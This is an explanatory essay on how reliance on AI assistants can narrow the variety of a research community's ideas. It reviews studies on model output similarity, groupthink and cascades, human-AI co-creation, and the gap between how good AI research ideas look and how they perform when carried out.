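# How reliance on AI-suggested ideas can distort a community's reasoning and priorities

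## What the worry is and the concepts it needs

A language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and answers in text. Most people use one through an assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that takes questions in ordinary language. Researchers, forecasters, policy groups and online forums use assistants to look things up, but also to ask what might explain a puzzling result, which arguments bear on a policy and what to work on next. Many scientists now use AI every day. An AI-suggested idea is a hypothesis, argument, plan or research direction that a person takes from a language model. The worry is that when a large share of a community's ideas comes from a few assistants, its members may come to think more alike, make the same mistakes and spend their effort on the wrong questions, even though each suggestion looked sensible to the person who took it.

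### A hundred researchers and three assistants

In an invented example, 100 researchers want to know why a region's honeybees are dying. Left to themselves, 35 would study parasitic mites, 20 pesticides, 20 a virus, 15 poor forage and 10 inbreeding. Suppose 80 of them first ask one of three similar AI assistants where to start. All three assistants tend to put mites first, which is reasonable because mites are well documented and easy to count. Most of the 80 follow the advice, and 71 of the 100 researchers end up studying mites, 6 forage and 4 inbreeding.

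Each researcher got a sensible answer. If mites are the cause, little harm follows. If the cause is poor forage, only 6 people are studying it instead of the 15 who otherwise would have, and the seventieth mite study adds much less knowledge than the tenth forage study would have. The imbalance may also mislead people about expert opinion. A funder who sees 71 of 100 experts working on mites will probably take that as 71 independent judgments in favor of mites, when most of them trace back to three similar assistants.

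A "plausible" idea here is one that looks right to a competent reader before anyone has tested it, whether or not it is true. The mite hypothesis is plausible in this sense. Homogenization is a fall in the variety of ideas across a group, regardless of the quality of each idea. The move from 35 to 71 is homogenization even if the average project is better designed than before. Priority-setting is how the field divides attention, people and money among the five questions, and in this example it changed without anyone deciding to change it.

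Philosophers have long asked when a person may believe what someone else tells them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* describes one view on which a hearer may accept an assertion unless there are stronger reasons against it; stricter views require evidence that the speaker is reliable. An assistant with a good record might pass either test, if the tests apply to machines at all. But the tests only cover whether one hearer may believe a speaker, so each of the 80 bee researchers could be justified in believing the assistant and the field could still do worse.

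### Four things people call groupthink

People often call such outcomes "groupthink". The word covers at least four different processes, and a shared AI assistant produces some of them much more directly than others.

In the strict sense, groupthink is poor group judgment caused by members' wish to agree. The psychologist Irving Janis developed the theory in 1972 from American policy failures, including the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation in Vietnam. He argued that close-knit groups, cut off from outside experts and led by someone who makes a preference known, censor their own doubts and stop looking for alternatives. Later research has supported only part of the theory. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years, none of which supported the full causal chain. Esser (1998), in *Alive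 and Well after 25 Years*, found fairly consistent laboratory support for the harm done by directive leaders but little for the role of group cohesion, which Janis had thought the most important condition.

An information cascade is a run of people who copy earlier choices and set aside their own evidence. It can happen even when everyone is perfectly rational and no one wishes to agree with the others. Economists set out the idea in 1992. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains it with people who decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each has a private clue that is right more often than not, and each sees what earlier people chose but not their clues. Ann follows her clue and adopts. Bob can work out Ann's clue from her choice. If his own clue agrees, he adopts too; if it disagrees, the two cancel and he tosses a coin. Suppose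 Bob adopts, and Carol's clue then points the other way. Ann certainly had a favorable clue and Bob probably did, so Carol does best to adopt anyway. Because she would adopt whatever her clue, later people can't infer it from her choice. Dan and everyone after him therefore face the same decision Carol did.

If each clue is right 70% of the time, Carol should still put the chance that adopting is correct at about 57%, despite her own evidence. Under the same rules, about one cascade in four settles on the wrong choice. A person acting alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so a long queue of people does only slightly better than one person, even though their combined clues would settle the question. Cascades break easily because the people in them are close to indifferent, so a little new public evidence can change their choice.

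Correlated error is the tendency of different sources to be wrong on the same questions. A crowd's judgment is good largely to the extent that its members' mistakes cancel out. There is some direct evidence about correlated error for the three assistants in the bee example. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions whose answers were already known. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means perfectly correlated errors, the three pairs of models scored between 0.74 and 0.82, while human forecasters typically score between 0.1 and 0.3. Some of that gap may come from the measure itself, because any two cautious forecasters miss in the same direction when the answer can only be 0 or 1. The models tested are also now old. Still, asking a second assistant looks like a weak way to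 check the first one's answer.

Premature convergence means settling on one approach before better ones have been tried. The field in the example is converging on mites. Whether this is premature depends on what the forage studies would have shown, and the field will be slow to find that out.

If each of the 100 researchers worked in a separate room, with an assistant and no other contact, groupthink in Janis's sense could not arise, because there would be no group to please. Nor could a cascade, because nobody would see anyone else's choice. But if the assistants were wrong about mites, most of the researchers would be wrong about them too, and they would still crowd onto one direction. A shared assistant can therefore produce correlated error and premature convergence without social pressure.

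A simulation gives a similar result under looser conditions. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) models scientists who can explore alone, copy a more successful neighbor or ask an AI system. They have no wish to conform, and they change their approach only when the change improves their results. When the system gave everyone the same advice, the community usually converged too early and did worse in the long run. The advice helped only if the problem split into fairly separate parts and the scientists relied on the system moderately. Advice fitted to each scientist's situation helped under a much wider range of conditions. Because the scientists also copy one another, the simulation doesn't isolate the AI system's effect as cleanly as the separate rooms do.

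Real communities will mix all four processes. Someone who never uses an assistant may still feel its influence through colleagues. In *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Grimmett quotes the computer scientist Zhivar Sourati, who expects people to feel pressure to match the style and reasoning of the AI users around them. Distinguishing the processes matters because they call for different remedies. A chair who invites dissent may reduce groupthink, and publishing everyone's private evidence would prevent Carol's cascade. Neither would help the bee researchers much, because they all have the same private reasons.

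### An early statement of the worry

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett gave an influential early statement of the worry in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They compared science to farming, where planting a single crop is efficient but lets a single pest ruin the field. They argued that science could become a monoculture in two ways.

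A monoculture of knowing arises when one way of asking and answering questions crowds out the rest. For example, when online studies became popular in social science before the AI boom, researchers used questionnaires more and observed behavior less, because questionnaires are easy to put online. AI tools favor questions that people can put in numbers and answer by prediction, so questions that depend on context or local detail may get less attention. A monoculture of knowers is a narrowing of standpoints, the backgrounds and experience from which people see a problem. A bee researcher who grew up on a farm where the hedgerows disappeared may think of forage first. An AI assistant's answers reflect the standpoints of its training text and its developers, though they can easily seem to come from no standpoint at all.

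A monoculture of knowing brings what Messeri and Crockett call the illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis but are exploring only those that AI tools are good at testing. The illusion arguably matters more than the narrowing, because researchers who knew their field had narrowed could correct it, but a steady flow of new mite papers looks like progress to the people working in the field.

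Messeri and Crockett's article is an argument and does not measure how far science has narrowed. It is mainly about which hypotheses AI tools can test. The claim that assistants *suggest* too narrow a range of hypotheses is related, but it needs its own evidence. Messeri and Crockett do not oppose AI in research. They say its potential benefits are worth taking seriously, and they see little risk in using it for routine tasks or tasks a scientist could do unaided. But expertise is only partial protection, because AI-assisted work may crowd out other work simply by being faster, even if every user is competent.

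*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) examines cases in which a single algorithm makes all the decisions in some domain. It concludes that the common objections to monoculture either fail or fall short of a general case against it, and argues that a quick analogy with agriculture shouldn't convince anyone. That seems right, but the objections it considers include systematic exclusion and the loss of individual agency, which concern the people an algorithm judges. A research community also has reason to want variety because it doesn't yet know which direction is correct.

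### The case for hope

There is a serious case that assistants will instead widen what people consider. Human communities also get stuck without AI. A problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, had been open for 60 years. Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced mathematics degree, solved it by prompting GPT-5.4. The mathematician Terence Tao told Scientific American for *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* that the experts who had tried it had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". They had all begun with the same standard moves, according to Futurism's *Mathematicians Claim Significant Discovery Using ChatGPT*, whereas the model's proof used a well-known formula that nobody had thought to apply. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a more famous Erdős conjecture, about distances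 between points, using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

In these cases, AI helped end premature convergence among humans. Mathematics makes this easier, though. Experts had to extract the argument from Price's raw output, which was poor, but they could then check it. By contrast, a strange suggestion about bees might take three summers of fieldwork to check.

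Assistants may also give outsiders expertise they lacked. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes an experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, who worked on real product problems alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI matched the quality of pairs without it. Technical staff working without AI leaned toward technical proposals and commercial staff toward commercial ones, but with AI both groups produced a balanced mix. Each person gained range without losing quality, but the company lost a difference between its two professions.

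Every member of a community can consider more ideas than before while the community as a whole considers fewer. A student quoted in *Generative AI Expands the Intellectual Reach of Course Based Undergraduate Research Experiences* (2026) said of AI-generated options, "I never thought about it like this." The student's range of ideas widened, but interviews about individual experience can't show whether other groups got the same options.

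Outsiders' gains from AI are also limited, and they may well acquire ideas faster than they learn to judge them. In an experiment at a large British firm, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, found that AI helped people in neighboring occupations catch up with specialists more than it helped those in distant ones, and that it helped more with conceiving a piece of work than with carrying it out. Hayati, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research*, followed 15 researchers who work across disciplines and found that AI output was hardest to verify when the researchers needed it most.

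### From a suggestion to a community's priorities

Five steps lead from an assistant's answer to the skewed field in the bee example. The first step, generation, requires that different people asking different assistants receive similar suggestions. In the second, acceptance, researchers adopt the mite hypothesis because it is plausible, without testing it as hard as they would test a rival's idea. In the third, pooling, the field or its funders add up the researchers' opinions as if each had been formed separately. In the fourth, search, people work on mites, report progress and draw others in, until too few are left studying forage to find anything. The fifth step is a shift in priorities, which is probably the slowest to reverse because the grants, students and laboratory equipment are by then committed to mites.

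## Why AI-suggested ideas resemble one another

Different assistants tend to suggest similar ideas, as the first of the five steps requires, though some of the best-known figures overstate the similarity. Its causes are less certain.

A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and picking from the likely ones, so the same question can get a different answer each time. The answers vary less when the model puts most of the probability on one of them. Two models will suggest similar ideas if they favor the same answers.

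### Four likely causes

The most obvious cause is that companies train their models on much of the same internet text and published research. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses solid electrolytes as an example. These are materials that could replace the liquid in lithium batteries. A few well-known families of materials dominate the published papers, so models trained on those papers may favor these families over less familiar chemistry. Journals also publish few failed experiments, so all the models lack information about the same failed approaches.

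This explanation is plausible but largely untested, because companies keep the details of their training data private and outsiders can't retrain a commercial model on different text to see what changes. One finding is consistent with it. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the background and central puzzle of recent scientific papers and asked for hypotheses. Every model proposed null hypotheses, which predict no effect or no relationship, less often than the scientists who wrote the papers. Scientists seldom publish null results, so few appear in the training data. But the scientists work from the same literature and still proposed more null hypotheses, which suggests that the models exaggerate the bias they inherit from their training text.

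The exaggeration matters more than the bias. If a model had learned exactly how opinion divides among the 100 bee researchers and answered in those proportions, it would suggest mites to 35% of its users and forage to 15%, and the field would stay as varied as before. The field in the example becomes crowded only if the model gives the most common answer more often than the researchers themselves do.

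Training on human preferences can make a model's most likely answers even more likely. After a model has learned from text, developers ask people to compare its answers, then adjust the model toward the kind those people prefer. Raters tend to favor answers that are familiar and fit what they already believe. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the adjustment squares the probability of every answer, then rescales the results to total 100%. The probability of answering "mites" rises from 35% to 52%, and that of "forage" falls from 15% to 10%. A second round takes "mites" to 80% and "forage" below 3%. This can happen even if no rater believes that mites are the only good answer.

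Of the four causes, preference training has the most direct experimental support. Bisht and colleagues cite 2023 work by Kirk and colleagues showing that it measurably reduces the variety of a model's output. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) add a possible reason. They collected 31,250 human ratings of model answers, 25 for each item, and compared them with the scores of reward models, programs that stand in for human raters during training. The scores matched the human ratings less closely when people thought several answers were about equally good, or when people disagreed. A reward model may therefore score one of several good answers above the rest, and training would then favor that answer even though people don't generally prefer it.

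Neither result explains why rival companies' models would tend toward the same answer rather than each toward a different one. They would converge if the companies' raters had similar tastes, or if the models had already picked up similar tendencies from their training text, but neither study tests this.

A third cause is that some models learn from other models. Developers can train a "student" model on the output of a "teacher", a process called distillation, and later models also learn from AI-written text on the internet. Bisht and colleagues cite two experiments. In one, by Cloud and colleagues (2026), a student picked up its teacher's habits even though it was trained only on number sequences the teacher had generated. In the other, by Shumailov and colleagues (2024), models trained on AI text over several generations lost the rarer kinds of output. Both effects are real in the laboratory,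 but how much they contribute to the similarity of commercial assistants is conjecture.

Bao and colleagues found no evidence that models from the same company resemble each other much more than they resemble competitors' models, and Bisht and colleagues found only a slight difference. The difference should be large if companies copied mainly from their own earlier models, so the cause of the similarity seems to be industry-wide. Common training text, similar raters, or distillation between companies would each have this effect, and the comparison doesn't show which is responsible.

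The fourth cause may be the users, since people with the same problem often ask about it in much the same words. Jiang and colleagues found that even paraphrases of a question could draw answers with identical phrases, so small differences in wording may not help. Larger differences probably do. A bee researcher who pastes in ten years of field notes should get different advice from one who asks why honeybees are dying. We can mostly only guess how similar researchers' real prompts are, but this similarity may matter a good deal because it is the only one of the four causes that users control.

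### How similar the answers are

Jiang and colleagues ran the best-known measurement of how closely AI answers resemble one another. They took 100 open-ended requests based on what real users had asked a chatbot, such as for a slogan or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each from every model. Their main results cover 25 models. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embeddings are usually compared by cosine similarity, a score that is close to 1 for texts that mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

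When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Some were identical, such as the nine-word motto that two versions of the Chinese model Qwen wrote for a self-help page. In the study's best-known example, the 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. On a two-dimensional chart, the 1,250 answers formed two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

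In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reexamined the time metaphors and found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones instead of two groups. They obtained 2,150 metaphors from Jiang's team, written by 43 models, and had another language model label what each one compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of the answers, thieves in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. In a fresh set from 15 newer models, rivers appeared in 80.5%. This distribution is hardly more varied than two groups would be, but it does show that the models already produce alternatives, which a better prompt could draw out. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it makes the models look more alike than most of the other topics would.

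Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious objection is to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with the similarity between answers to *different* requests, which was only 0.1 to 0.2. But any two metaphors about time share a topic, a length and a style, even if one is about a river and the other about a thief. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. A score of 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers contain the same idea. Some of the effect remains, because the pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

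Jiang and colleagues also did not measure how varied people's answers would be. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a thousand people might do so nearly as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but they didn't use the supposedly human answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes another experiment, in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave standard tests of verbal creativity to 22 chatbots and 102 people. On most of the tests, a single chatbot did as well as the average person or slightly better. But the chatbots' answers were significantly more similar to one another than the people's were. Raising the chatbots' randomness settings made their answers nonsensical before it made them more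 varied.

### Whether similar text means similar ideas

Most of these results rely on embeddings, which measure text, but a research community cares whether the ideas are the same. For example, "Varroa destructor infestation drives colony loss" and "tiny parasites are killing the hives" state the same hypothesis with almost no words in common. "Mites weaken bees by feeding on them" and "mites weaken bees by spreading a virus" look alike but call for different experiments.

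*StructSim* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested how well embeddings track experts' judgments of similarity. Twelve engineers saw a design idea, such as a measuring cup for blind people, with two variants, and chose the variant closer to the original. The embedding model that Jiang and colleagues had used agreed with the engineers' majority choice in 52% of 233 cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

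That figure understates how well embeddings work, because the researchers designed many of the cases to be difficult. When one variant kept the original's core mechanism, the other changed it, and both changed the details of construction, the embedding model picked the right one 94% of the time. When both variants kept the core mechanism and only one changed a detail, it was right 3% to 5% of the time, far worse than guessing. So embeddings can often detect a change in the basic idea, but they are unreliable about finer differences. Even this slightly overstates their ability, since they scored only 60% when one variant matched the original in both mechanism and construction and the other matched in neither, which should have been the easiest case.

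A second test by the same team shows that embeddings can also make a reworded idea look new. With each of two methods, the team picked ten ideas that should add the most to an existing set of 40. One method used embeddings of the whole text, while the team's own method first split each idea into its purpose, mechanism and construction. On a novelty scale from 1 to 5, the engineers gave the picks from whole-text embeddings an average of 2.12 and the picks from the team's method 3.37.

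Embedding scores can thus make a set of ideas look more or less varied than it is, so they are a poor way to count ideas. They are most useful for comparing two sets of answers to the same question, because much of the error should then affect both sets alike.

### Ten hypotheses from ten models

In the experiment closest to the bee example, Bisht and colleagues gave 12 models from four companies the full text of 102 recent papers, 50 in materials science and 52 in biology, and asked for a new hypothesis that went beyond each paper. Every model answered ten times per paper. In materials science, two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for answers from two models from the same company and 0.64 for answers from models from different companies. In biology the three figures were 0.76, 0.71 and 0.69.

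They then estimated how many distinct hypotheses a set of ten contains, with a measure called the Vendi score. It works as follows:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair among the ten hypotheses and put the results in a ten-by-ten table, with a 1 wherever a hypothesis meets itself.
2. Divide every entry by ten and find the table's eigenvalues. These are ten numbers, λ₁ to λ₁₀, that add up to 1 and show how evenly the hypotheses spread over independent directions.
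3. Compute the entropy, H = −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ, which is larger when the eigenvalues are more even.
4. The score is e raised to the power H.

If all ten hypotheses are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If all ten are completely unrelated, every eigenvalue is 0.1, and the score is 10. If seven are copies of one idea and three are copies of an unrelated idea, the eigenvalues are 0.7 and 0.3, and the score is about 1.8, a bit less than 2 because the split is uneven.

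| Effective number of distinct hypotheses in a set of ten | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Ten answers from one model about one paper | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| One answer from each of ten models about one paper | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Ten answers about ten different papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

The score in the first column is mostly the average similarity in another form, so a value of 3.6 doesn't mean that ten models supply between three and four ideas. If every pair in a set of ten has the same similarity *s*, one eigenvalue is (1 + 9*s*)/10 and the other nine are (1 − *s*)/10 each. This gives a score of 3.1 when *s* = 0.72, the average for a single model, and 3.8 when *s* = 0.64, the average across companies. Both are close to the published values. The score therefore has the same weakness as the average similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with different ideas typically have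 a similarity of about 0.70, and ten hypotheses at that level would score only 3.2 even if no two of them shared an idea. Their requests were different from those of Bisht and colleagues, so 0.70 may be the wrong benchmark for scientific hypotheses.

The comparison between the rows is more reliable. With the paper, instructions and number of answers fixed, replacing one model with ten raised the score by 0.7 in materials science and 0.5 in biology. This closed about a fifth of the gap to the score for ten different papers in materials science, and about a tenth in biology. Consulting nine more assistants therefore gives a researcher a little more variety.

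Two features of the design probably make the models look more alike than they would in ordinary use. The models had to base each hypothesis on a gap or open question identified in the paper, and most papers identify only a few. Ten human scientists given the same instructions might well produce similar hypotheses too, but the experiment did not include any. The comparison set of hypotheses from ten different papers is also a very high bar for variety, because those hypotheses differ in topic simply because the papers do.

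### Models that reason before they answer

Most of the strongest current assistants use reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. There is some evidence that these models produce more varied ideas. Bao and colleagues studied 19 ordinary chat models, five reasoning models and two systems that search the web at length. For any given paper, the chat models' hypotheses were the most alike of any group. The reasoning models' hypotheses differed more from one another, from the chat models' hypotheses and from the human authors' own.

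According to Bao and colleagues, model size alone does not explain the difference. They suggest that a reasoning model in effect works through several points of view before settling on one. In the bee example, a chat model may name mites immediately, while a reasoning model might start with mites, take into account that losses are worst near large single-crop farms, and answer forage instead.

The finding is a reason to be more cautious about applying older measurements of chat models to today's assistants. But five reasoning models are a small sample, the comparison again uses embeddings, and a wider spread of hypotheses may simply include more bad ones. The reasoning models also still proposed null hypotheses less often than people did. Newer models still show the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured. Schaeffer and colleagues assembled a set of 15 models, including ones as recent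 as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and metaphors that the same model wrote in repeated attempts had an average similarity of about 0.8.

### From the models' answers to people's ideas

People rarely pass on an assistant's answer unchanged. They choose among its ideas, combine them and rewrite them, and experiments suggest that this restores some of the variety that the models lack.

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) made the pattern well known. In the experiment, 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, while others could get up to five short story ideas from a language model (described later by Doshi, Hauser and their co-authors in *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). Independent readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, but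 those stories were also more similar to one another.

The effect can be stronger in brainstorming. In 2024 Lee and Chung reported that people who used ChatGPT to think up gifts, toys and new uses for household objects produced ideas that others rated as more creative. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed the same data and found that the sets of ideas produced with ChatGPT were consistently less varied. In the toy task, the most extreme case, only 6% of the ChatGPT ideas were unique, against 100% of the ideas produced without it, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). An idea counted as unique if it did not overlap with another by a measure of text similarity. The exact percentages therefore deserve some caution, although the measure alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

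*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to research, because half of its tasks involved proposing hypotheses. One task was to explain why the stars might be disappearing from the night sky one by one. People working alone suggested aliens draining the stars' energy, a passing cloud and an artist erasing an illusion. Three sample answers from the AI model all involved dark matter, or something like it, moving across the galaxy.

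The researchers compared several ways of working, collecting 50 answers per task for each. Copying the model's answer improved quality the most, saved the most effort and reduced variety the most. When people finished a draft the model had started, or the model finished one they had started, the answers varied more than copied ones but less than those of people working alone.

They also worked out how variety changes as more people adopt the same AI system. Take variety to be the average difference between the answers of two people chosen at random. If a share *x* of the population uses the system, both people use it with probability *x*², neither does with probability (1 − *x*)², and exactly one does with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). Variety is therefore

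D(x) = (1 − x)² · D_HH + 2x(1 − x) · D_HA + x² · D_AA

where D_HH is the average difference between two people who work alone, D_AA is the difference between two who use the system, and D_HA is the difference between one of each.

Suppose D_HH and D_HA are both 0.6 and D_AA is 0.2, so that the formula reduces to 0.6 − 0.4*x*². When 10% of people use the system, variety falls from 0.6 to 0.596, which nobody would notice. It falls to 0.5 at 50% adoption, 0.34 at 80% and 0.2 at 100%. The last fifth of people to adopt cause more than a third of the total loss. If the system's ideas are unusual by human standards, so that D_HA is larger than D_HH, the first few users add variety. In either case, a community that checks for harm early on may find none.

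Editing AI drafts can restore some of the variety they lack, and how much it restores depends on what people are trying to do. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, ran two experiments, in which 200 people wrote short stories and 400 people wrote product pitches. Participants with an AI assistant could use it freely, and most asked for at least one complete draft. The drafts were very similar to one another, and many of the stories began with "I woke up". Participants then revised the drafts, asked for changes and added their own material. Their final texts were much more varied than the drafts, though by most measures still less varied than the work of people without AI.

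Half of the participants could earn a bonus for originality and half for technical quality. Among those with AI, participants offered the originality bonus wrote more varied texts, though the difference was statistically significant only in the larger experiment. They kept using the assistant but copied less of its text. This is encouraging for research, which also rewards originality. However, people with more experience of AI relied more on its suggestions and wrote more similar texts. The story experiment had people plan their stories before they could use the assistant, so it is better evidence of AI's effect on the writing than on the ideas.

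Separate evidence indicates that writers also adopt an AI assistant's ideas. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), an experiment on writing with AI suggestions, one assistant was set up to be critical, and 18.6% of its suggestions were about "addiction and distraction". The topic appeared in 14.5% of that group's final texts. People wrote more about the topics the assistant raised more often, even in sentences they composed themselves, and they felt in control of their writing. Deleting an assistant's sentences does not remove its influence if the writer has already taken up the topic.

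The average effect across such experiments is modest. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people using AI with people working alone. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect of *d* = 0.334, meaning that AI use raised similarity by about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random piece of work made with AI would be more typical of its group than a random piece made without AI about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. The effect persisted under different methods of analysis, and publication bias did not explain it.

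The effect was stronger when people solved a defined problem, such as improving public transportation, than when they did an open-ended exercise, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Choosing a hypothesis about why bees are dying is much more like the transportation task. But most of the evidence comes from volunteers doing short creative tasks in fields where they had no special knowledge. An expert who already has views about bees may be harder to sway.

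### After the assistant is gone

The similarity seems to persist after people stop using AI, though the evidence is thin, so a community may not recover its variety just by working without AI for a while. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) followed 61 college students through a week of creative tasks, with a follow-up 30 days later. One group used ChatGPT for five days and then had to do without it. Their creativity, which had risen with ChatGPT, fell back to its earlier level on the seventh day and was still there at the follow-up. Their ideas, however, remained more alike than those of students who had never used it.

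De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that the similarity carries over into later tasks, but they call this evidence preliminary because it comes from a small group of studies. They compare it to fixation, a well-known psychological effect in which seeing an example makes it harder to think of anything different. People ordinarily see different examples and so fixate on different ideas, but users of the same assistant may see the same example and fixate on the same idea. A bee researcher who stopped using AI might still think of mites first, though a month-long experiment with students can't show whether that would happen to someone with years of experience.

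## Why a plausible idea passes for a good one

In the second of the five steps, acceptance, a researcher takes up the mite hypothesis because it looks right. Nobody can test every idea before deciding whether to work on it, so people rely on signs such as a clear and detailed plan, a good fit with what they already believe, or a resemblance to projects that succeeded. These signs work fairly well for human proposals, because a colleague who can write four coherent pages about forage and colony loss has usually spent weeks thinking about it. A language model can produce those pages in a minute. It has learned from its training text what good proposals look like, and preference training rewards answers that people like on first reading, before anyone has tested them.

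Suppose that 10 of every 100 research ideas would work. When people write them up, 9 of those 10 look good, and so do 18 of the 90 that would fail. A good-looking idea then has a 9 in 27 chance of working, or one in three. Now suppose an assistant writes up the same 100 ideas so well that 54 of the 90 failures look good. The chance falls to 9 in 63, or one in seven. A reader who still assumes one in three will overestimate a good-looking idea's chance of working by more than a factor of two.

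### Research ideas before and after people tried them

The best evidence on whether this happens in research comes from two linked studies at Stanford. For the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked 49 researchers who study how computers process language to propose one new prompting technique each, meaning a way of instructing a language model to get better results. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given the same task. It produced 4,000 ideas on each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and then ranked them. The team used a language model to put every proposal into the same style, after which experts could not tell the AI's ideas from the humans'.

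Seventy-nine researchers then wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from. They gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could be due to chance. Better prose can't explain the AI's advantage because all the proposals were written in the same style, though the AI's were about 30% longer. The experts also didn't submit their best ideas. Most of them thought up their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on.

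The reviews also show that people can tell little from an untested idea. Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst ideas, and the other half agreed with those picks 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reviewers' overall scores closely followed their excitement about an idea and had almost no relation to how feasible they thought it was.

In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out these ideas. Each researcher received one idea at random, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Of the 43 ideas, 19 came from experts and 24 from the AI system. Another 58 researchers reviewed the results, again without knowing the source of each idea.

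| Average score out of 10 | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than those of the experts' ideas on all four measures. They also ended up lower on all four, but with only 43 projects, that reversal could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but not that they were worse.

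Reviewers of the original proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that the outcome was hard to predict but that the paper would deserve acceptance anywhere if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of the finished projects could see when a method barely beat a simple alternative or needed too much computing power. Some AI proposals also included work that was too expensive to carry out. One called for native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, which excited a reviewer of the proposal. The researcher who carried out the project used an AI judge instead, and a later reviewer named this as a weakness. Human evaluations were replaced in this way for six AI ideas and none of the experts' ideas, but excluding those six didn't change the result.

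Part of the fall in scores is probably luck. Before anyone carried them out, the 24 AI ideas averaged 6.0 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the first study. The 19 expert ideas averaged 4.8, compared with 5.1 for all 49 expert ideas in that study. Since reviewers agreed so little, a second set of reviewers would probably have scored both groups closer to the first study's averages. Measured from those averages, the AI ideas still fell by about 1.4 points and the experts' ideas by 0.3.

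The model is now several generations old and the ideas all concerned prompting, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current assistants or other fields. An idea's scores before execution were mostly only weakly related to its scores afterward, and the AI ideas that had most excited reviewers tended to end up less exciting than the other AI ideas. This less noticed result may matter more than the gap to a community choosing what to work on.

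### What scientists look for in a suggestion

Bao and colleagues asked a much larger group to judge hypotheses from their 26 models. They contacted the researchers who wrote 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and 6,749 took part. Each received five AI hypotheses based on their own paper and rated them for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt them. This produced 25,139 sets of ratings.

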